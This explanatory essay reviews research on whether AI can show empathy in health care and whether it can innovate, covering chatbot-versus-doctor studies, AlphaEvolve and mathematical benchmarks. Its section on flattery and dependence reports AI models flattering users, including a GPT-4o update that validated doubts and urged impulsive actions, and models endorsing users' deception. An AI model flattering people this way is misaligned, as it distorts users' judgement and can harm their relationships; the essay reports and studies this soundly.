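In health research, "empathy" usually means cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) and communicating that understanding. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a review of the field, points out that people who say AI cannot empathise because it cannot feel are applying a stricter standard than health care normally does.

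Cognitive empathy is the easiest kind of empathy to test against agreed answers. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which ask, for example, what someone in a short story probably feels or what would calm them down. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in earlier studies. The questions are multiple-choice and about imaginary people, so the scores do not show how well a model would understand a real patient who is hiding something.

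Most other experiments measure expressed empathy by asking people to rate a reply. None of them measures affective empathy in whoever wrote the reply, including the doctors and volunteers.

### Chatbots and doctors

In 2019 the Topol Review, which the British government commissioned to plan the health service's use of technology, concluded that empathy and compassion are an essential human skill "that AI cannot replicate". In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of the 36 patients and supporters interviewed also presumed that empathy is uniquely human.

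The best-known early evidence against the Topol Review is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues. They took 195 medical questions from a public Reddit forum where doctors answer as volunteers, and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after its release. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without being told which was which. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6 percent of 585 judgements, and rated 45.1 percent of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the doctors' replies.

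The professionals rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on a single five-point scale, and they may have been rating something other than empathy. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained at length how to rinse the eye and when to get help. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy and the doctor's scored 2.33.

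Another person had run into a metal bar and had a headache and a lump. ChatGPT's reply expressed no sympathy and gave only long, careful advice, but it also scored 4.67 for empathy to the doctor's 2.33. All three judges preferred it, even though they rated the quality of the doctor's information slightly higher. They seem to have counted effort as good bedside manner. That is reasonable when a busy doctor makes the effort, but ChatGPT writes long answers to nearly everyone. Its replies averaged 211 words, and the doctors' averaged 52. The judges were also co-authors of the study, and the difference in length may have helped them guess who wrote each reply.

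*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots' and professionals' empathy from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot was rated significantly more empathic than the professionals, who included surgeons, nurses, mental health professionals and staff who handle complaints. The two exceptions both involved dermatologists.

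In the 13 studies the reviewers could pool, the chatbots' replies scored on average 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals'. So if you picked one reply of each kind at random, the chatbot's would score higher about 73 percent of the time.

The results behind the average ranged from a lead of 2.08 standard deviations for ChatGPT, in answers to patients' complaints, to a lead of 0.99 for dermatologists. Only one study used a questionnaire that researchers had validated as a measure of empathy. ChatGPT led by 0.15 in that study, which means its answer would be rated more empathetic in about 54 percent of random pairs. The study used only four patient emails, so it doesn't outweigh the others, but it is a reason to doubt that the true difference is as large as 0.87. In another study, ChatGPT did not score significantly higher than plastic surgery staff when it had to be brief.

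All the raters were observers judging written text, not the patients who had asked the questions. Only two of the 15 studies involved staff answering their own patients with access to their records. The doctors were also often in a hurry. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* argues that paperwork, fixed procedures and burnout have pushed doctors into behaving like bots, and that the chatbots' higher ratings are therefore unsurprising. If so, the ratings reflect working conditions in medicine as much as they reflect AI. The comparison may still be useful to a hospital choosing between a chatbot and its overworked doctors, but it doesn't show what a doctor with more time would write.

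Chatbots do not always outscore doctors, even in writing. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* covers explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, based on scenarios at a single hospital. Thirty health professionals rated the doctors' texts and the AI's about equally, with 43 and 42 percent scoring at least 4 for empathy. Texts that the AI drafted and doctors revised reached 85 percent.

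### Crisis responders and other people with time to write

Comparing AI with people whose only task is to write something kind is fairer than comparing it with busy doctors. For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. The human replies came from the best five of ten online workers in the first two experiments and from five Toronto crisis line volunteers in the other two. Across the four experiments, 556 participants rated both replies in each pair for compassion on a five-point scale and chose the better one.

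| Human writers | AI's lead, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors shown | Chose AI, authors hidden | Chose AI, authors shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected online workers | 0.65 points | 0.27 points | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis responders | 0.83 points | 0.38 points | 74% | 62% |

The table covers the two experiments in which the researchers revealed the source of each reply to half of the participants. Even these participants preferred the AI's replies on average. The AI's lead was larger for replies about bad experiences than for replies about good ones.

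This answers the complaint about hurried doctors, but the crisis responders were still working outside their speciality. They had trained to help distressed callers by telephone, where they can hear distress in a caller's voice, ask questions and wait for answers. In the experiment, they wrote to an imaginary stranger. The selected online workers did just as well, which suggests that the task required little of what crisis responders learn.

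The participants also weren't the people who needed comfort. A 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak addressed this by asking participants to describe a complicated situation in their own lives, then sending them a reply. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people who received AI replies felt more heard, better understood and more connected to the writer than people who received human ones. But Yin and her colleagues also varied what they told participants about the source, and any reply did worse when participants thought it came from AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people who received correctly labelled replies felt equally heard whether the reply came from AI or a human.

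Wenger and colleagues then let people choose between human and AI replies. In three of their four experiments, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were accurate. In the fourth experiment, 148 people described six situations of their own and said for each whether they wanted a person or an AI to reply. Within about a day they received up to two real replies, which they rated.

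| Experiment | Human writers | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Selected online workers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Online workers, replying to participants' own stories | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The leads are in points on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first experiment and for empathy in the rest. People had a modest preference for hearing from a human, but they gave the AI's replies higher ratings when they chose them. About a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth experiments chose AI most of the time.

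The AI's lead fell from 0.83 to 0.18 when better human writers replaced the research assistants. The quality of the human writers clearly matters, but it may not explain the whole drop, because the situations also changed between those experiments. The AI had no reliable lead over the better writers in how connected people felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed.

Letting people choose also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Participants may have taken their most painful situations to a human, and those are probably the hardest to answer well. In that case the human writers would get lower ratings for a reason unrelated to their skill. An experiment could check this by asking people which they prefer and then sometimes overruling their choice.

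### The effect of the label

Comparing human replies with AI replies mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of who readers believe wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues separated the two by sending everyone AI-written replies but telling some people that a human had written them. According to a summary from Hebrew University, where Rubin and Perry work, the nine studies had more than 6,000 participants, who found the messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a person had written them.

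The effect appeared across different reply lengths, delays and several language models. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings. The effect came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because who wrote a reply affects whether they share your sadness but not how useful their suggestion is.

The experiment in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* also found that labelling advice as AI lowered its empathy ratings, by 0.27 standard deviations. The penalty was almost the same when the label said that a human and an AI had produced the advice together. A doctor who revises AI drafts, as in the intensive care study, could therefore write better letters but lose part of the benefit by disclosing that AI was involved.

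Nautilus describes another of Perry's experiments, in which 40 percent of people were willing to wait up to two years for a reply from a person. Some of them may not have taken the question seriously, since a reply that late would not help much with a current problem. But if they meant it, they wanted something other than quick comfort, perhaps to know that somebody had heard them.

The label is also unfair to human writers. If AI text becomes common in condolence letters, readers may begin to doubt sincere letters from people, as the suspicious participants did.

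### Speech, treatment and longer contact

These experiments used short texts, usually a single reply. Empathy from a doctor or a friend also involves tone of voice, silence, touch and remembering what someone said last month. Howcroft and colleagues note that nodding and leaning forward matter in consultations, and that none of the studies they reviewed compared a modern voice chatbot with health professionals.

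One trial in their review came closer to ordinary care. At an outpatient reception in China, software transcribed patients' spoken questions, a language model answered, and other software read the answer aloud. A human supervisor could block unsafe answers. The trial included 2,164 patient queries, and raters found the system more empathic than nurses working without it by 0.79 standard deviations. However, the raters read transcripts, so they could not judge how the nurses or the machine sounded. Patients at a reception desk also tend to ask where to go and which doctor to see.

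A 2025 trial from Dartmouth College tested longer contact with a chatbot. Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, and gave some of them one called Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by about half in the Therabot group, much more than in the waiting-list group. Users rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies had rated theirs with human therapists.

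The Therabot trial's results are hard to reconcile with the view that a chatbot cannot give therapeutic help. They are much weaker evidence that a chatbot can replace a therapist, because the trial didn't compare Therabot with therapists, and staff monitored the conversations. The results also don't show that expressed empathy caused the benefit, because Therabot taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which people can also learn from a workbook.

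Rubin, Arnon and colleagues had proposed a distinction that fits these results. They expected AI to do well with patients who mainly want practical tools and badly with those who want human connection. They added that people don't always know which they need, and that the need can change during treatment. They were most worried about repeat callers to crisis lines, since research finds that people call mainly to have someone to talk to. A trial could test the distinction by asking patients beforehand what they want, randomly assigning them to a chatbot or a therapist, and following both groups for a year.

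### The argument that empathy needs feeling

Some researchers think that no such trial could show that AI empathises. Perry (2023) puts her claim in her title, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) make a similar claim about medicine and nursing in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*. They think the obstacle is one of principle, which better engineering would not remove.

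Perry and her co-authors set out the argument most fully in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*. They expect AI to match or surpass people at recognising emotions, so they do not deny it cognitive empathy. But they say it does not share joy or sorrow, so any reply claiming to share them is untruthful. They also say that AI cannot show real care, because human care takes limited time and emotional energy. People choose whom to give these to, usually those closest to them, so when someone gives them to you, you learn that you matter to that person. A chatbot's reply takes it almost no effort, and it would have responded just as warmly to anyone else.

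Each part of this argument needs separate treatment, because the parts fail or hold up for different reasons.

If empathy counted only when the giver chose the recipient, most professional empathy would not count. Volunteers on a crisis line answer whoever calls next, and a good nurse is kind to patients she would never have picked as friends. Perry could answer that the volunteer still chose to give up an evening for strangers, but then the value comes from what the volunteer gave up, not from the caller being singled out.

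The point about effort has some experimental support. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought the writer had made more effort, and that this perceived effort mattered more for human writers than for AI. But the same people thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have believed this, or they may have been describing how much work the reply would have taken a person. Either way, a chatbot can seem to have made an effort without making one, which is a reason to think both that its warmth works and that it misleads people.

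The objection that AI doesn't feel could mean that feeling helps people understand others. Halpern, a psychiatrist, has long argued that a doctor's emotional response to a patient guides the doctor's attention to what matters and encourages the patient to say more. Researchers can test whether AI misses things because it lacks this response, for instance by comparing how often chatbots and doctors discover what a patient is most worried about. Even if human doctors need feelings for this, machines may be able to do it another way, just as Deep Blue won at chess without the intuition that chess masters use.

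The point could instead be about honesty, since "I feel your pain" is false if the speaker feels nothing. Rubin and Perry's experiments suggest that people care about this, because the label made the most difference when replies claimed to share a feeling. But a chatbot can leave out such claims and say that losing a parent is one of the hardest things people go through, which is true whoever says it.

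Finally, someone may simply define empathy as affective empathy, much as Jefferson would not accept a sonnet unless the machine had felt something. By this definition, a person who reliably comforts others but feels nothing isn't empathic either, and rating experiments are irrelevant. There is nothing wrong with this definition, but it doesn't imply that chatbots cannot comfort people.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI empathy makes recipients feel and sets aside whether it is real. People get tired of empathising, avoid it with strangers and favour their own ethnic or religious group. ChatGPT did none of this when the researchers tried prompts based on classic psychology experiments. They add that people often tell a machine things they would hide from a person, because they are less afraid of being judged.

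The conversations Inzlicht and colleagues had with ChatGPT are weak evidence that it is impartial, and a larger study might well find biases. But their main argument does not depend on its being impartial. If someone is alone at three in the morning and a chatbot's reply makes them feel better, that is a benefit whether or not the chatbot feels anything. Inzlicht and colleagues also insist that users should know they are talking to a machine, and accept that people may feel most cared for when they believe someone made an effort specifically for them.

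The two camps agree on more of the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Inzlicht and Cameron helped run the experiments in which people preferred to hear from humans, and Perry's group got its results with AI replies that people believed were written by humans and found empathic. The camps disagree about whether a reply can be good empathy if the recipient would value it less after learning that it came from an AI.

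None of these experiments investigated whether a machine could ever feel with someone. Most of the researchers assume that current AI has no feelings, but this is not an experimental result, because there is no agreed test for experience. In a later article, Perry, Rubin and Arnon claim only that AI "at least in its current form" lacks the emotional and motivational kinds of empathy. The "never" in Perry's earlier title needs a further argument that no future machine could have feelings, or could have anything to lose by caring.

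### Flattery and dependence

A person who cares about you will sometimes tell you that you are wrong. Inzlicht and colleagues warned that AI might be too accommodating to do this, and could encourage selfish or harmful behaviour by sympathising with it. This was mostly speculation when they wrote, but there is now evidence for it.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them.

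Myra Cheng and colleagues measured chatbot flattery in a study released in October 2025. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again.

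This last result is a problem for how researchers measure expressed empathy, because a reader who enjoys being agreed with may give a harmful reply a high score. In the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the AI beat the crisis responders on "validation", which was measured partly by whether the reply agreed with the person. Agreement does no harm to someone who is grieving, but when someone wants to send their sister a furious message, the caring reply might be to suggest waiting until tomorrow.

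Dependence is harder to study, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more and chatbots may also make people lonelier. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, either by text or with one of two kinds of voice. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the difference shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day, in any form, tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialize less with other people. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, they cannot say whether heavy use caused the loneliness.

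In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own method of detecting attachment, and the attachment may have benefited some of these people.

Inzlicht and his co-authors also raise the possibility that people who get used to a listener that never tires will find their friends disappointing. Testing this would require following the same people for years. The comparison should include people who previously had nobody to talk to, because their alternative to a chatbot may not be a patient friend.

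Flattery is probably easier to fix than dependence. OpenAI was able to withdraw its update, and developers can train models to sympathise with a feeling without endorsing a plan. To check whether this training works, researchers would need to test how models reply to people who are in the wrong, then ask those people some weeks later whether the advice helped.

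## Innovation: from recombination to new mathematics, 2022 to 2026

Claims about innovation are easier to test than claims about empathy, because people can check whether an idea existed before and whether it works. Lovelace's view that a machine cannot originate anything still has many supporters. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have usually based their argument on how language models learn.

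### What counts as new

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three forms of creativity.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Someone joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | A poet compares old age to winter |
| Exploratory | Someone finds new things that the accepted rules allow | A composer writes another fugue |
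| Transformational | Someone changes the rules, which makes new ideas possible | Mathematicians drop one of Euclid's axioms and get new geometries |

Boden thinks AI can model all three. She did not promise that anyone would ever engineer a new Shakespeare, but wrote that lesser examples of AI creativity were already common in 2009.

She also separates ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolgirl who proves Pythagoras' theorem on her own has an idea that is new to her, though other people had it more than 2,000 years ago. She may have needed as much talent as they did. A language model that finds a proof missing from its training text has shown ability, even if someone published the proof in 1975. If the model only repeats the 1975 paper to a researcher who has never read it, it may help the researcher, but it has shown little ability and added nothing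 to human knowledge.

People who say that AI can only recombine existing pieces rarely say what the pieces are. Every English novel recombines English words, and every proof recombines known rules of inference. The Wright brothers' aeroplane combined a glider with a petrol engine and propellers. If recombining words or rules of inference counts, the claim rules out very little. It is more interesting if the pieces are whole ideas that people have already written down.

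The line between exploring and transforming is also less clear than it appears in the table. A program that searches possible sets of rules is exploring, but each new set it finds transforms what anyone following those rules can do.

### The argument that AI can only recombine

In the popular version of the argument, common in online essays, a language model learns which words people most often put after others, so it returns whatever has been most popular. If it ignores past usage, it can only choose at random, like a monkey at a typewriter, and no program can find the one good manuscript among trillions of pages of gibberish. Supporters add that we know how the method works, so we can see what it will never do. They compare the method to subtraction, which can take us from 5 to 2 but not from 2 to 5.

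But subtraction can take us from 2 to 5 if we subtract −3. The conclusion depended on an unstated assumption that we can't use negative numbers. The argument about language models also leaves out some of what developers put into them.

Language models generalise from similar cases rather than looking up past sentences and counting what came next. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sequences, so most longer questions have no earlier copies to count. GPT-3, for example, solved sums that were missing from its training text. Training on problems with checkable answers also strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, whether or not people usually write that way.

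Felin and Holweg (2024) make a more careful case in *Theory Is All You Need*. They accept that a language model produces sentences nobody has written before, but compare it to a translator, which finds new ways of saying the same thing. They argue that AI is "backward-looking and imitative" because it learns from past data, whereas people form theories about how the world works and test them by intervening in it.

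Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633 that has learned from everything published up to then. Someone asks it about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. They expect the model to call Galileo deluded, because most of the text it learned from is by Aristotle, Ptolemy and their followers. They think it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, because it can judge truth only by how often people have stated a claim.

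It may well answer that way. But Galileo had observations as well as books. In 1610 he saw through a telescope that Jupiter has moons and that Venus goes through phases like our Moon's. Many learned people who relied on books rejected his view too. The thought experiment shows that reading is not enough to settle a question in astronomy, for a person or a machine. It doesn't show what a model would do if it could request observations and receive the results.

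The model can also produce more than its answer to a plain question. Someone could tell it to assume that Venus circles the Sun and ask what an observer should see. A good model might work out the phases of Venus despite all the books in favour of Ptolemy, and a telescope could confirm them.

Felin and Holweg's other main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed that flying machines were impossible. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about nine weeks later. Felin and Holweg conclude that new knowledge needs "data-belief asymmetry", in which a belief goes beyond the evidence and leads people to gather more.

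This describes the Wrights well, but the belief alone did not set them apart. Otto Lilienthal and Samuel Langley also believed in flight against the odds, and Lilienthal died trying. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example in which the unlikely belief was true. The Wrights benefited from having a way to find out which of their beliefs were false. They broke flight down into lift, propulsion and steering, and in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings in it. A machine can easily produce unlikely hypotheses, so the harder questions are whether it can choose sensible ones and whether they get tested.

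LeConte's mistake also casts doubt on Felin and Holweg's own conclusion. He looked at the fliers of his day, found what limited them, and concluded that no machine could do better. Felin and Holweg look at how language models learn and conclude that a model "inherently" cannot go beyond what its inputs cover. They are more cautious in a footnote, where they say that they are discussing past and current AI and that future systems might reproduce the human abilities they describe.

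In an article that the publisher dates to 3 December 2024, Felin and Holweg also cite François Chollet's ARC puzzles as a test that AI had not yet passed. OpenAI's o3 did well on the first set of those puzzles later that month.

### What search and checking add

The monkey at the typewriter fails because nobody can read all its pages. In some fields, a computer can check the output instead. It can run a program and time it, add up the sides of a shape, or go through a proof line by line. AlphaGo's play could also be checked automatically, since every practice game ended in a win or a loss.

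Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's suggestions works. Without a way to check them, the good suggestion is useless, because it looks much like the other 9,999. If the model makes 50,000 suggestions, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one works, and an automatic check can find it.

Checking helps even more when partial success also earns a score. Suppose a solution needs 15 separate improvements, each of which takes about 100 tries to find. If the computer can recognise and keep each improvement, it needs about 1,500 tries in total. If it had to guess all 15 at once, it would need about 10³⁰ tries. Prediction still matters, because a model that has read a lot of code will suggest useful changes far more often than random typing would.

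This answers the claim that a computer can never pick out good ideas, but only for problems where someone can write a program to check them. Nobody has written a program that reliably recognises a great novel, and testing a new drug takes years. A score that only registers complete success would not help much either, because a nearly right attempt would score the same as a completely wrong one.

### AlphaEvolve

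AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, adds this kind of search to language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function. The person can also add instructions, equations or relevant papers.
2. The system picks a program from its database, along with some other programs that scored well, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
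3. A language model suggests specific changes to the code. DeepMind used a fast model for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it. Easy tests come first, so that bad programs fail quickly.
5. The program and its score go into the database, and the process repeats.

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend a lot of their time multiplying matrices for graphics and neural networks. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of single numbers, because each of the four entries in the answer is the sum of two products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For example, his method computes

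p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Adding p and q cancels the a₁₁b₂₂ terms and leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. This alone saves no multiplications, but the method reuses p and q for other entries.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 matrices, so Strassen's method can be applied twice and takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. According to Novikov and colleagues, nobody in 56 years had found a method for ordinary numbers that takes fewer than 49 and can be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. Some methods take fewer but can't be applied this way. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

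AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. The researchers supplied the original program, a standard one that starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they come close to a valid method. A rewritten version scored well if it found methods with few multiplications from many different random starts. The final version came out of 15 changes, which included adding random noise during the search and penalising values that were far from whole or half numbers. The penalty was partly the researchers' idea, because their prompt had asked for nearly whole numbers.

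The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. A matrix with 4,096 rows allows six levels, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the method needs about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It may not run faster, because additions and moving data in memory also take time.

DeepMind also tested a version in which the language model kept receiving the original program instead of the best ones so far. This version did clearly worse, which supports the view that the feedback contributed something that prediction alone did not.

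### Checking the 48 multiplications

Anyone can verify this result without trusting DeepMind. A method for multiplying 4×4 matrices is correct if 4,096 equations hold exactly, and a computer can check them almost immediately. Outside mathematicians soon checked the result and went further.

AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and make the arithmetic more expensive. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed them. They relied on the fact that for suitable matrices U, V and W,

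(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W,

because V and V⁻¹ cancel. A method for multiplying matrices therefore still works after a change of this kind, with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. Dumas and his co-authors found a change that turned all the coefficients into ordinary fractions. They attached a program to the article so that readers can verify the result. They call their version a first step towards practical use.

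In a footnote to their article, Dumas and colleagues also mention that Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before DeepMind's paper. This makes it less clear who deserves credit. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* also credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme.

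AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications, but its scheme was apparently new, not Kaporin's in another form. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives a test for whether a scheme that uses complex numbers has an equivalent without them. AlphaEvolve's scheme has one, which Moran, Schwartz and Yuan recovered by a different route from Dumas and colleagues. Kaporin's does not, so the two schemes cannot be equivalent in this sense.

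The scheme AlphaEvolve found was not a rearrangement of known schemes, and it answered a question that specialists had been unable to answer for decades. The recombination argument does apply to the search program, which combined standard programming tricks such as adding noise to a search.

### Sixty-seven more problems

A single success could be luck, but in DeepMind's first tests on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. Some improvements were large enough to see. The side of the smallest known regular hexagon that holds twelve hexagons with sides of length 1 fell from 4.000 to 3.942. Others were tiny. The best known bound in a problem by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

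*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) followed in November with a larger set of tests, covering 67 problems. The team included Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The researchers say experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with more traditional methods, but that AlphaEvolve needed much less supervision for each new problem.

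They usually had it search for the best example of a fixed size, but sometimes they asked for a program that works for every size. This is harder because the system has to spot a pattern in small cases and extend it. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think, another Google system, then proved that the construction works and found a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In another case, AlphaEvolve's suggestion inspired Tao to write a paper of his own.

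Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs using only the strongest language model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. They suspect that the cheaper models' different, usually poorer suggestions kept the search from getting stuck. On one easy problem, running the cheap model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total, but on a harder problem the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

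The system struggled with problems where small improvements do not raise the score smoothly, and it sometimes missed known solutions. Problems that need hands-on experiments are outside its scope.

Specifying what one wants can also be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores led the system to valid solutions. Georgiev's team reported needing only a few hours, perhaps because a familiar kind of problem is quick to set up once someone has learned how, and because well-known mathematical problems often come with an obvious score.

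### Research ideas before and after testing

Most research ideas cannot be scored automatically, so experts have to judge them. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford compared ideas from people with ideas from a language model. They asked 49 researchers in language technology to write a project proposal on one of seven topics. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team put all the proposals into a similar style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the system had written each one.

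The reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human researchers' ideas 4.84. They considered the AI's ideas slightly less feasible. The comparison was not entirely fair to the researchers, because most of them had thought of their idea on the spot and may have been saving their best ideas for their own papers.

A proposal can sound original because it is a bad idea that sensible researchers wouldn't try, so in 2025 the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas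 scored higher on several measures, though 43 projects are too few to be confident that the human ideas were better.

Together, the two studies show that reviewers overrated the AI's proposals. This is a reason to distrust any claim about AI creativity that relies on ratings of untested ideas, just as ratings of a single kind message are weak evidence of whether it helped. The studies do not show that AI cannot have good research ideas, since some human ideas also did badly and the model dates from 2024.

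### When many people ask the same model

The Stanford team also noticed that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas their system generated per topic were distinct. Generating more ideas does not help much if most of them are repeats.

The same thing can happen when many people use one model. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for a starting idea. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative and better written, especially when the writer had scored low on a creativity test. But those stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone.

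Lennart Meincke and colleagues found a stranger example in data from another study, where people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine participants, working separately with ChatGPT, all named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

This is a problem for groups more than for individuals. A magazine editor who receives 300 similar stories is worse off, even if each author has written a better story. Research may face the same trade-off. Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million scientific papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers an almost 5 percent narrower range of topics. Scientists who adopt AI may differ in other ways, and most of the AI in those papers predated chatbots, so this is only indirect evidence about language models.

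People working together also copy each other, which is why some brainstorming methods have everyone write down ideas alone first. Using several different models, or thinking alone before asking one, might reduce the problem. Georgiev's results with mixed models offer some support for using several, though they come from a search with automatic scoring.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has had the fastest progress and some of the most confusing announcements. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, contains research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems. According to the technology outlet QbitAI,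 it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated.

That is a large improvement in problem-solving, but the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. In Boden's terms, the solutions were new to the model but not new in history. Epoch therefore also keeps a list of unsolved problems, one of which is to find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications.

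Even experts can confuse new and old results. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers, some obscure, that already contained solutions. Weil deleted his post. Bloom still found the literature search useful. Since then, AI has contributed to solutions that seem new, including the proof that Liam Price got with ChatGPT's help.

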